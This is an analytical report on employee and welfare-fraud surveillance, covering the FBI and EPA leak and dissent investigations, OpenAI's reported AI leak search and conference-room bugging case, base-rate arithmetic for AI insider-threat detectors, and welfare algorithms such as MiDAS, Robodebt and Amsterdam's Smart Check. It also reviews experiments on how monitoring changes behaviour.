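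The tools' wider reach is therefore documented, as is a change in their purpose from protecting classified information to preventing unauthorised disclosures in general. This does not establish whether the bureau has used them to protect its leaders from embarrassment. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, whether he had ordered polygraph tests to find the sources of news stories about his alleged drinking. Patel replied that career staff ran a long-standing review process for "any and all leaks -- especially of baseless information".

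That answer is odd, because a baseless story may damage someone's reputation but can't reveal a secret. Still, Van Hollen asked about polygraphs, not the new software, and presented no proof that Patel had ordered them. The exchange shows that the director had a personal interest in some leak inquiries, but not that he misused one.

The FBI lists the monitoring and the watermarks under "Transparency of Government and Promoting Public Trust", next to a request for staff to answer freedom of information requests faster. They do not appear under the more obvious heading, "Insider Threat", which includes money for background checks and polygraph training.

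### The Environmental Protection Agency

The best-known claim that officials used AI to look for disloyalty is much less certain. DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had a stated mission to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse across the government. In April 2025, *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, a Reuters article, cited two anonymous sources who said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE was using AI to monitor Microsoft Teams and other software, reportedly for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source gave a similar account.

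None of the three described seeing the system. They relayed what appointees had told managers about another team's work. Their agreement is decent evidence that the appointees gave the warning, but weaker evidence that it was true, since all three may have heard it from the same people. An appointee who wanted staff to keep quiet could also have largely achieved that with a false warning. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had deployed the AI.

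*Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI*, a Guardian story by Berg and Gedeon, cited another anonymous EPA employee, whose managers had given the same warning at a meeting. Those managers may only have been repeating the Reuters story. The reporters also obtained an email in which a manager at an association of state water officials warned that the EPA's calls, online meetings and calendar entries were going into "an AI tool". The manager mentioned an AI notetaker in one meeting but did not know who was analysing the results. Many offices use notetakers just to produce minutes, so its presence is weak evidence of monitoring.

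The EPA's denials varied. It told The Daily Beast (*Musk's DOGE Goons Accused of Using Secret Weapon*) that the Reuters report was "categorically false" and that it was not monitoring or transcribing calls, meetings or calendar entries. The second denial didn't mention emails or chat messages. The agency acknowledged to Reuters that it was looking at AI to improve "administrative efficiencies" but said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It didn't directly address whether AI was monitoring staff. The White House said none of the Guardian story was true.

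Some 17 months after the Reuters story, its anonymously sourced claims had been neither confirmed nor refuted. The watchdog group American Oversight requested documents from the EPA and DOGE within days of the story. PEER (2026), an organisation that supports environmental civil servants, asked the EPA in March 2026 for any keyword lists used on staff messages and any dashboards scoring employees on "ideological neutrality". The request isn't evidence that such dashboards exist. PEER noted that the agency had still not explained in detail how its AI systems worked. That September, PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) announced a challenge to the agency's refusal to release its assessments of "high-impact" AI tools. An agency could refuse because it was hiding surveillance, or because it disliked releasing internal papers.

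The EPA searched the accounts of employees who had criticised its leaders. On 30 June 2025, employees published a "Declaration of Dissent" accusing the administration of disregarding science and mistreating staff. *Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter* (Bogardus, 2025) reconstructs the agency's response from its own emails.

An official colour-coded 215 names from the letter and found that 160 belonged to current employees. When the organisers took the names offline, another official recovered them from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. On 3 July the agency put 145 people on leave. It searched their work computers and email accounts, and asked whether they had used government resources to view and sign the letter. The agency later suspended most of them without pay. The employees' union counted ten notices of proposed dismissal and six dismissals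 of staff still on probation.

The EPA put 139 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticizing its leadership. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Puts 139 Employees on Leave Who Criticized Leadership* (2025), the agency promised "zero tolerance" for officials "unlawfully undermining, sabotaging, and undercutting" the administration's agenda. An employer may have a fair reason to ask whether someone used an office computer for a political campaign, but this justification is much broader. Describing a public letter as sabotage shows how a vague word can extend a security rationale to criticism.

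None of the reporting on this investigation mentions AI. The officials relied on public signatures, a spreadsheet and a free website. Better technology would have mattered more if they had wanted to find employees who agreed with the letter but hadn't signed it, because that would have meant reading thousands of people's messages.

The manual search also left a written record, because political appointees consulted lawyers, human resources staff and the chief information officer mostly by email. A reporter later obtained those emails. If one official could have asked a model for a list of likely critics, fewer colleagues would have had the chance to object, and there might have been fewer emails to request.

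Leaders can also get such information without monitoring software. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump ally offered Zeldin dirt on EPA staff*, reported that an ally of the president had offered EPA head Lee Zeldin damaging material about employees. Right-leaning operatives had sought staff emails in the years after Trump's first term.

### OpenAI's leak search

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was using a "special version" of ChatGPT to find employees who leaked to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises the account, which came from a single unnamed person familiar with the matter.

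According to that person, when a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the model, which can search company documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The model looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. OpenAI engineers had separately described an internal AI agent that could search much of the same material, which makes the report plausible but doesn't confirm it.

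The method works by elimination. Imagine a company with 3,000 employees and an article that contains three secrets. One was in a document that 400 people could open, another in a Slack channel with 150 members, and the last in a memo sent to 60. If access were random, the expected number of people who had seen all three would be

3,000 × (400/3,000) × (150/3,000) × (60/3,000) = 0.4.

A single name left on the list would therefore look very suspicious, but access isn't random. The 60 people who received the memo may be senior managers, most of whom are also in the channel and can open the document, so the list could easily contain 40 innocent people. It could also miss the leakers if two employees had each given the reporter part of the story, since neither might have had access to all of it.

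Investigators could do this by hand, but they would have to find every copy of each secret, including paraphrases in casual messages. A language model extends their reach by making that search practical for each new article. Companies have long tried to find leakers, however, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI used the tool to look for union organisers or critics who had not spoken to the press.

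### A recording device in a conference room

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. The case is the strongest support for insider monitoring at an AI company, although the charge is still unproven. OpenAI confirmed that it had found a device and dismissed the employee, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

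According to the criminal complaint, the device turned up on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The engineer had no authority to enter the room. It had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed him near it about six times that month. He had also used an internal tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it recorded him entering and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

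OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and where it had come from, and identified the employee who had planted it. The complaint relies on more ordinary evidence, so it isn't clear how much the models contributed. The company reported no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what he wanted to do with the recordings. If the charge is true, the investigation probably stopped him from recording more confidential discussions about the company's technology, but it's unknown how much damage those recordings would have done.

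Routine logging helped the investigation, which depended on records that OpenAI kept about people who had done nothing wrong, such as office video and searches in a work tool. But OpenAI began with a hidden microphone and placed the extra camera in one room. It didn't need to judge anyone's opinions or scan everybody's messages for discontent.

The case also makes the anonymous account of the leak search more believable, because OpenAI has publicly described using its models to trace an act to an employee.

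### Protecting model weights without exposing whistleblowers

An AI company's model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, are unusually valuable to steal. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. A thief could remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and the company could not cut off access or take the copy back. If the model can break into computer networks or help design weapons, the theft would endanger the public as well as cost the company money. Even a critic of workplace surveillance should want the company to monitor access to the weights closely.

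Yet the leak search that The Information described would do little against someone who steals weights for a foreign government or a competitor, because the search starts with a published article and such a thief has no reason to contact a journalist.

Model weights are also far larger than almost anything a whistleblower would need to disclose. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte. If the company limited each account to sending 10 gigabytes a day outside its network, one account would need 100 days to copy the whole model. A memo about a failed safety test might be 100 kilobytes, a ten-millionth of the size. The company could block or investigate huge transfers without reading anyone's correspondence.

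Such a limit wouldn't stop an administrator who could switch it off, or someone who walked out with a hard drive. The company would also need to restrict who can reach the weights and require a second person to approve any copying. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers also concluded from the recording device case that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Access controls can prevent a theft, while a leak search can only identify a suspect afterwards.

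The conflict is harder to avoid with secrets that fit on a page. A better training method might be worth a fortune to a competitor, and an employee could explain it in two minutes. The person who planted the recorder was presumably after secrets of this kind. A company can't use file sizes to tell a leak of such a secret from a warning, and some warnings include the secret. For example, an employee might be unable to explain why a new model is dangerous without describing how the company trained it.

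A tool that traces articles to employees by matching information and checking who had access to it would work equally well whether the article revealed a trade secret or a safety test that managers had ignored. Other employees who believed that the company could trace any article might also stop reporting dangers to outsiders. Reporting to a regulator instead would avoid the news story that starts the search, but it helps only if the regulator has the authority and expertise to act.

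OpenAI could reduce this risk by requiring someone independent of its management to approve each search, and by refusing to search for the sources of articles that mainly reveal dangers or misconduct. Some cases would still be hard to judge, because a source can have mixed motives and an article can contain both a warning and a valuable secret. OpenAI has not published a list of the articles its security team has given to the model. Such a list would show which kind of source the team has been trying to find.

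## Audits and accuracy tests: how often the flagged are guilty

When a leak search narrows 3,000 employees to 40, 39 of those 40 are innocent if only one person talked to the press. Any system that looks for rare wrongdoing has this problem.

### The arithmetic of rare guilt

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 staff, 20 of whom are malicious insiders. Its software flags 95 percent of the guilty and 1 percent of the innocent. It therefore flags 19 guilty people and about 1,000 innocent ones (1 percent of 99,980). Only about 1 flagged person in 54 is guilty, although a vendor could truthfully say that the software classifies about 99 percent of staff correctly.

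In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of guilty people the system catches and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged person is guilty is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than catching more insiders. If the software caught all 20 insiders, still only 1 flagged person in 51 would be guilty. If its false-positive rate were instead 0.01 percent, it would flag about 10 innocent people along with the same 19 insiders, and about two in three flagged people would be guilty. A flagged person is as likely to be guilty as innocent when *f* is roughly *s* × *b*, which here is 0.019 percent. A false-positive rate of 1 percent is about 50 times that.

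The rates also need a time period. If 0.01 percent is the daily false-alert rate and the software scores everyone on 250 working days, an innocent employee has a 2.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰) of at least one false alert during the year, or about 2,500 people out of 100,000. This calculation treats each day as independent, but in practice false alerts would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those with odd hours or unusual jobs.

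Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent spares about 990 innocent people an investigation, which is a benefit of better AI. It also removes a practical limit on watching everyone. If an investigator needs ten hours per alert, 1,019 alerts take over 10,000 hours, and an employer that can't afford this has a good reason to monitor only the staff who handle its most sensitive material. Twenty-nine alerts take 290 hours, so the same employer could monitor all 100,000 employees. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, presents this as progress. It notes that current detectors produce far more false positives than analysts can review, and suggests that agents could let organisations routinely run insider-threat detection on all their staff.

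### What insider-threat detectors achieve in tests

Employers rarely share their staff's logs, so researchers mostly use CERT, a set of simulated logs from Carnegie Mellon University and ExactData. It covers sign-ins, emails, web visits, file use and USB drives at a fictional organisation over about 500 days, and a few of the employees are scripted to act as insider threats.

*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used these data. Nearly half relied on a version with 70 insiders among 1,000 people, and fewer than a quarter used a harder version with 5 among 4,000. Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble". In the easy version, the detector from the example above would flag about 67 guilty and 9 innocent people, so 88 percent of those flagged would be guilty. In the harder version, the same detector, with the same error rates, would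 flag about 5 guilty and 40 innocent people, so only 11 percent would be guilty. Even the harder version has six times as many insiders per employee as the organisation in the example.

Detectors have improved on these data. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) combined evidence from several kinds of log and cut false alarms on part of CERT from about 80 a day to about 6. But a simpler method in the same tests raised less than one false alarm every two days and caught almost nobody, so a low false-alarm rate alone is little evidence that a detector works. CERT is also not real company data, although the paper describes it that way, so the improvement may not carry over to a workplace.

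In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on a different simulated firm, with 2,904 records from 51 days. On data from before the insiders had done anything wrong, eight of the models each flagged about 2 percent of innocent staff, typically 1 person out of 48. Another flagged 6 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 people, or 81 percent.

Later in the simulation, an attacker tricked an employee called Chris over the phone and got into his account. All ten models spotted the attack, but eight also classed Chris as a suspect. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him because the strange session came from an unfamiliar device while he was working normally on his own device. A more capable model can protect an innocent person in this way, and newer models may well do better still.

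However, a test on 48 innocent people can't establish a very low false-positive rate. If a system raises no false alarms among *n* innocent people, the statistical "rule of three" gives 95 percent confidence only that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*, or 6 percent for 48 people. To support a claim of 0.01 percent per person, a tester would need about 30,000 innocent people and no false alarms. CERT's 4,000-person version is also too small.

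A detector can also flag people for who they are. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines detectors that read a text record of each employee's day and score it as more suspicious the worse the model predicts its words. The record includes the person's place in the organisation and simulated personality traits as well as their activity. When the main detector scored the whole record, it ranked an insider's day of misconduct above one of the same person's normal days 68 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). When it scored only the activity, this rose to 85 percent. Replacing the profile in a record with someone else's made the same activity harder for the model to predict, and so more suspicious. The usual accuracy measure hides this problem because more than 99 percent of its comparisons are between different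 people.

### From simulated offices to real ones

Glasser and Lindauer, who made CERT, explained in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) that synthetic data can confirm that a system finds the top 0.1 percent of USB-drive users. But it can't show that those users are more likely to be malicious, because the simulated insiders behave the way their designers think insiders do.

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate samples of logs for realism. CERT scored 1.78 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for logs from a competition between real students. The researchers also built their own simulated companies, each with 20 employees played by language models. Detectors trained on CERT typically flagged all the innocent activity in these companies. Because the companies were also artificial, and small, the result doesn't show what would happen at a particular firm, but it suggests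 that a detector's high score on one dataset may say little about its accuracy on another.

Microsoft has published figures from real workplaces in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026), which describes an agent that investigates security incidents for tens of thousands of customers. Over 120 days, 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1 percent correct. That is far better than 1 in 54, but the agent starts from incidents that other software has already flagged, so its base rate is much higher. It also looks for attacks in general, which is mostly a different task from judging whether an employee is disloyal. The customers' grades can't reveal attacks that the agent missed.

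The cost may matter more here than the accuracy. A typical investigation used $2.04 worth of computing, so an employer could have an agent investigate all 1,019 suspects from the first example for about $2,100. Costs this low could remove the practical limit on mass monitoring even if the false-positive rate stayed at 1 percent.

### Michigan and Australia: averaged wages

Benefit fraud is more common than sabotage, so with equally accurate tests, a larger share of the people flagged by agencies will be guilty than of those flagged by employers. Two of the worst failures had a simpler cause than a low base rate and did not involve machine learning.

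Michigan's unemployment agency used a rule-based system called MiDAS to find fraud. According to the magazine Government Technology, it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007. The widely reported figure that 93 percent of its findings were wrong comes from an early state review that covered only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

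In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reports that it re-examined 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70 percent of them. The reversal rate was 85 percent for the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44 percent for the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The investigators' cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much human review helped. But the 44 percent rate shows that adding a person didn't make the process reliable.

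According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The system had classified these overpayments as fraud, which carried penalties. Michigan Public reported that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. After the review, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

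Other people had been paid correctly. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer reports the $6,000 as a quarterly total. If the agency spreads it evenly across the quarter, she seems to have earned $462 every week, including the seven for which she truthfully reported no earnings. Partway through its review of the cases that had involved staff, the agency traced 72 percent of reversals to this kind of averaging, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

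Australia made the same mistake on a larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had told the benefits agency. Where the figures differed, claimants had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2020 the government promised to refund about A$721 million it had collected on 470,000 debts, and a royal commission later condemned the scheme as unlawful. The government dropped debts based on averaged income without working out who had actually been overpaid, so the refunds don't give an error rate.

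More advanced AI would not have fixed either system, because no model can recover a person's weekly wages from a quarterly or annual total. The agencies needed either better records or a rule against accusing anyone without them.

### The Dutch childcare scandal and Smart Check

Machine learning played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than many retellings suggest. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Families lost savings and homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. From 2013 the authority had used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check, and the model used whether the applicant was Dutch as one indicator. The data protection regulator found this use of nationality discriminatory. But officials had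 also pursued parents without the model, and the officials themselves insisted on full repayment. The inquiries established what happened to the families but did not measure how often the model was wrong.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications on 15 pieces of information, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background. A high score sent the application to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists examined the code and designed tests that the city ran on its own data.

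Which group the original model was biased against depends on the measure. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 44 percent of non-Dutch people and 26 percent of Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, 40 percent of Dutch people did not warrant investigation, compared with 33 percent of non-Dutch people. Both can be true because the share of applications that deserved investigation differed between the groups. When that share differs, an imperfect model generally can't equalise both measures, so somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

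Engineers reweighted the training data, and in tests most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared. The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right applications, and Amsterdam shelved it that November.

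The base rate probably explains part of this failure. More than half of the training examples were cases that deserved investigation, but caseworkers had ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. In the original model's results for Dutch applicants, 60 percent of flags were right. If only 7 percent of those applicants had deserved investigation and the model had distinguished them from the rest equally well, about 1 flag in 9 would have been right. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have prevented the excess flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

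Caseworkers were biased too, and wrongly investigated women more often than men before the city introduced the model. The audit also has a weakness, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Still, Amsterdam measured its errors, let outsiders check them and stopped after a three-month pilot, while Michigan's system ran for 22 months.

### Britain's fairness analyses

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning since 2021 to assess requests for advances, which support people until their first Universal Credit payment. It was still using the model in April 2026, according to *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). The model flags suspicious requests before payment, and a caseworker reviews each flagged request.

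An internal analysis, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Neither the finding nor the department's view establishes whether the model is fair. The model scores around a million people a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, and in a group that large even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Judging its fairness requires knowing how large the disparities are and whether they reflect real differences in fraud. The department could find out by investigating a random sample of requests, whatever their score, and comparing the false-positive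 rates of different groups.

Later scrutiny has been mild. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) describes its statistical analysis as experimental and weighs it against the scale of fraud and the delay to claimants. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality, asked the department for assurances and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action.

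The delay harms claimants even when the caseworker clears them. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. That is about £570 each, for people who have said they can't pay their bills without the money.

### Money flagged, money stopped and fraud proved

Anti-fraud analytics also have successes, but agencies count them in ways that are easy to confuse. A system flags money when it marks a payment as suspicious, and an agency stops money when it withholds the payment or recovers it. Fraud is proved only when a court or an administrative body finds that someone cheated.

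The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of US inspectors general, searched pandemic relief records after the money had been paid out. It linked roughly $79 billion from three programmes to stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind* gives this figure and other official results from a report sponsored by Socure, a company that sells identity checks. The flagged $79 billion may include legitimate payments, because an invalid number can be a typing error. Even if a tenth of it had gone to honest applicants, a simple check before payment could have caught about $71 billion.

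The Treasury's Do Not Pay service has stopped some improper payments, but its figures don't show exactly how much money it saved. In the first year of a pilot with the government's full death records, it "identified, prevented, or recovered" $113.5 million in improper payments, about 23 times what the pilot cost. That total may include payments that were identified but never stopped or recovered. Even if only a quarter of it was money saved, the pilot would have been worthwhile.

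AI made a clearer contribution to the Treasury's screening for cheque fraud, which prevented or recovered more than $1.9 billion over fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Whether a cheque is forged or a payee has died is a narrow factual question. Answering it requires no judgement about anyone's character and little new surveillance. Death records sometimes wrongly include living people, but they can prove the error far more easily than someone with a high risk score can prove their honesty.

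Other large figures are further from money actually saved. A system that looks for people claiming benefits in two states flagged about $1.3 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025. A Treasury team forecast that 19 more datasets could prevent $28 billion. Britain's benefits department was spending about £70 million over three years on analytics, with a target of saving £6.1 billion by 2030–31, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

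Legal access to existing databases may be a more urgent need than better technology. In fiscal year 2024, only 4 percent of US federal programmes had completed the legal steps for using all of Do Not Pay's databases, though the government has since shortened the process. None of these savings figures account for the harm to honest people whose payments arrived late or who gave up on a claim. Randomised trials of identity checks can help measure that harm.

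## Controlled experiments: how monitoring changes behaviour

The most reliable way to measure how monitoring affects people is to choose at random whom to monitor, or how, because random assignment tends to make the groups alike in everything else. When researchers can't randomise, an accident of timing sometimes provides a usable substitute.

### Theft in restaurants

Monitoring can reduce the wrongdoing that justifies it. In *Cleaning House* (2013), Pierce, Snow and McAfee examined about two years of records from 392 American restaurants in five chains. The chains had bought Restaurant Guard, a program that searches sales records for signs of theft by waiters. In one common trick, a customer pays cash for a drink, and the waiter moves the drink to another table's bill and keeps the money. The program sent managers a weekly report on the most blatant cases, with the employees' names.

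The supplier's team installed the software at one restaurant after another, in an order that depended on the team's travel schedule rather than on which restaurants had the most theft. Although Pierce and colleagues did not randomise who got the software, this rollout let them make a "difference-in-differences" comparison. If theft fell by $30 at a restaurant that had just received the software and by $6 over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting for it, the estimated effect of the software would be a $24 reduction. This estimate is valid only if theft would have followed the same trend in both groups without the software.

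Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 per restaurant per week. The effect grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7 percent, more than 120 times the measured fall in theft. Either the waiters had also been stealing a lot that the software couldn't detect, or they sold more to make up for lost income. Tips rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests better service and supports the second explanation. Some waiters may have switched to kinds of theft that the software missed, but if most had, revenue would probably not have risen.

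Most of the improvement came from people who kept their jobs. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave than others, but they rarely left soon after a report, so managers probably hadn't dismissed them. The program analysed sales for particular dishonest acts. It didn't read messages or estimate who was unhappy, so the study is good evidence for checking tills but provides little evidence about the broader products employers can now buy.

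Pierce and colleagues cite a 2002 field experiment by Daniel Nagin and others on call-centre staff who solicited donations. When the risk of an audit went up, some workers invented fewer donations. Others behaved much the same whether or not anyone was checking. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the second group seemed to act out of loyalty to the employer, and strict monitoring may wear this loyalty down.

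### Biometric payments in India

India's rural employment scheme promises each rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Officials could steal from it by claiming wages in a real villager's name for work that nobody had done, then keeping the money. The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to stop this with Smartcards, which required a villager's fingerprint before a bank worker paid out the wages.

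*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. They surveyed about 8,000 households, according to J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*. After two years, only about half of all payments in the chosen subdistricts used the cards. The researchers counted every chosen subdistrict, including those where the rollout had stalled, so their results show the effect of attempting such a reform.

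Leakage, the money the government paid out but recipients never received, fell by 41 percent in the employment scheme. That was worth $38.5 million a year, more than nine times what the system cost. In the state's pension programme, which also used the cards, leakage fell by 47 percent, or $3.2 million a year. The money went to villagers instead of lowering government spending, and their earnings from the employment scheme rose by 24 percent.

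The cards did not exclude eligible people on average. The share of households that had worked on the scheme rose by 7 percentage points from 42 percent, apparently because officials who could no longer invent work had to provide some. Pension enrolment didn't change, and Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that poorer households lost out. About nine in ten people who had been paid through the cards preferred them. But VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* warns that Andhra Pradesh has a more capable administration than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project.

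The same three economists, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, found a much worse result when the state of Jharkhand tightened identity checks for subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025) reports that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

Only part of that study was randomised. According to its 2020 working paper, the randomised part covered 15 million people and tested only the fingerprint requirement. The requirement did not reduce leakage, and people who had not previously registered an ID lost about 10 percent of their benefits. Leakage and benefits both fell later, when the state began using the fingerprint records to decide how much grain to send each shop.

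In Andhra Pradesh, villagers without a card could still collect their wages, and the system mainly made it harder for officials to steal. In Jharkhand, a family that failed the identity check could go without food. Because similar technology had different effects, an agency that promises savings from identity checks should have to explain what happens to an honest person whose fingerprint doesn't match.

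### The hidden costs of control

Many arguments against monitoring at work draw on a laboratory game that the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006. One player, the agent, starts with 120 units of money and decides how many to give to another player, the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can leave the agent free or impose a minimum, such as 10 units. A selfish agent would give nothing if free and 10 if controlled, so a principal who expects selfishness should impose the minimum.

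In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, agents gave about 23 units on average to principals who left them free, but only about 17.5 to principals who required them to give at least 10. Agents who gave less under the minimum tended to see it as a sign of distrust.

The result has not held up well. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) called their attempt to repeat this version of the game an "unsuccessful replication". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) ran a larger test for *Hidden costs of control*, repeating the experiment four more times with 476 people. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the drop was usually too small to make control a bad choice for the principal.

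Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then paid another 228 people a flat fee, so their choices in the game didn't affect their earnings. This time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem readier to punish distrust when it costs them nothing, which is a good reason to be cautious about any study that asks people to imagine a monitored job.

The game also contains no surveillance, since the principal only sets a minimum, so it is better evidence about distrust than about monitoring. People's reactions also depend on why someone imposes the control. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2007), Schnedler and Vadovic found that people reacted less negatively to a minimum when it applied to everyone, or when it protected something the principal already owned. An employer can use both justifications for guarding the till, but can't claim to be treating everyone the same when singling out a critic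 for closer inspection.

### Side effects in real tasks

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students for a real job. The students had to take home boxes of euro coins, identify where each coin came from and return the boxes by an agreed date. The researchers monitored some students for mistakes, but none for lateness or theft. Monitoring improved the work only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. It had no effect on theft, and about 10 percent of the students stole coins.

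Monitoring may even increase the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Thiel, in *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, summarises a survey and an experiment. In the survey of more than 100 employees, monitored staff admitted to more rule-breaking, including stealing equipment and working slowly on purpose. That could be because employers install monitoring where staff already misbehave, a problem the experiment avoids. Mellor (2022) reports that among 200 American employees given a series of tasks in the experiment, those told they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat.

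Thiel attributes this to a weaker sense of responsibility. People may feel less need to keep themselves honest when a system is in charge of doing it. Fair treatment by managers can reduce the effect. The idea is plausible, but the participants were doing short tasks for researchers and had no career at stake, so they may have cheated where a waiter wouldn't have.

### When AI does the watching

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes four experiments that compared AI with human monitors. In one, 157 students joined a video call and worked in groups on ideas for a theme park. The experimenters told some groups that a research assistant was evaluating them, and others that an AI was. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas, regardless of how many it had produced. Each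 student then worked alone for five minutes.

Students who thought an AI was watching came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those with a human monitor. When asked for feedback on the study, 31 percent of the AI group criticised the surveillance, against 7 percent of the human group. The research assistant in the first experiment had left the call and come back, so a repeat with 117 people made the two conditions more alike. The gap narrowed to 6.2 ideas against 7.7.

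The "AI" was a video-call account that the researchers controlled. Some students complained that it had misjudged them, which was reasonable because it sent everyone the same criticism. A model that could detect when people were busy writing might have annoyed them less. Schlund and Zitek also had no group without monitoring, so they can't show that AI monitoring reduces output compared with none. They describe the lower output as resistance, but feeling less free statistically explained the students' criticism of the monitoring and not their lower output. The students may have produced less because the AI distracted them.

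The size of the effect is uncertain as well. Researchers often express a difference between groups as *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation. With *n* people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*).

The repeat study had about 58 people per group, so it could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.52. It found an effect of 0.43 on the number of ideas, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.80, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

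*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people accepted tracking more readily when only technology did it, because they worried less about what another person would think of them. This seems to contradict the results above, but a tracker that gives people private feedback differs from one that reports on them to their boss.

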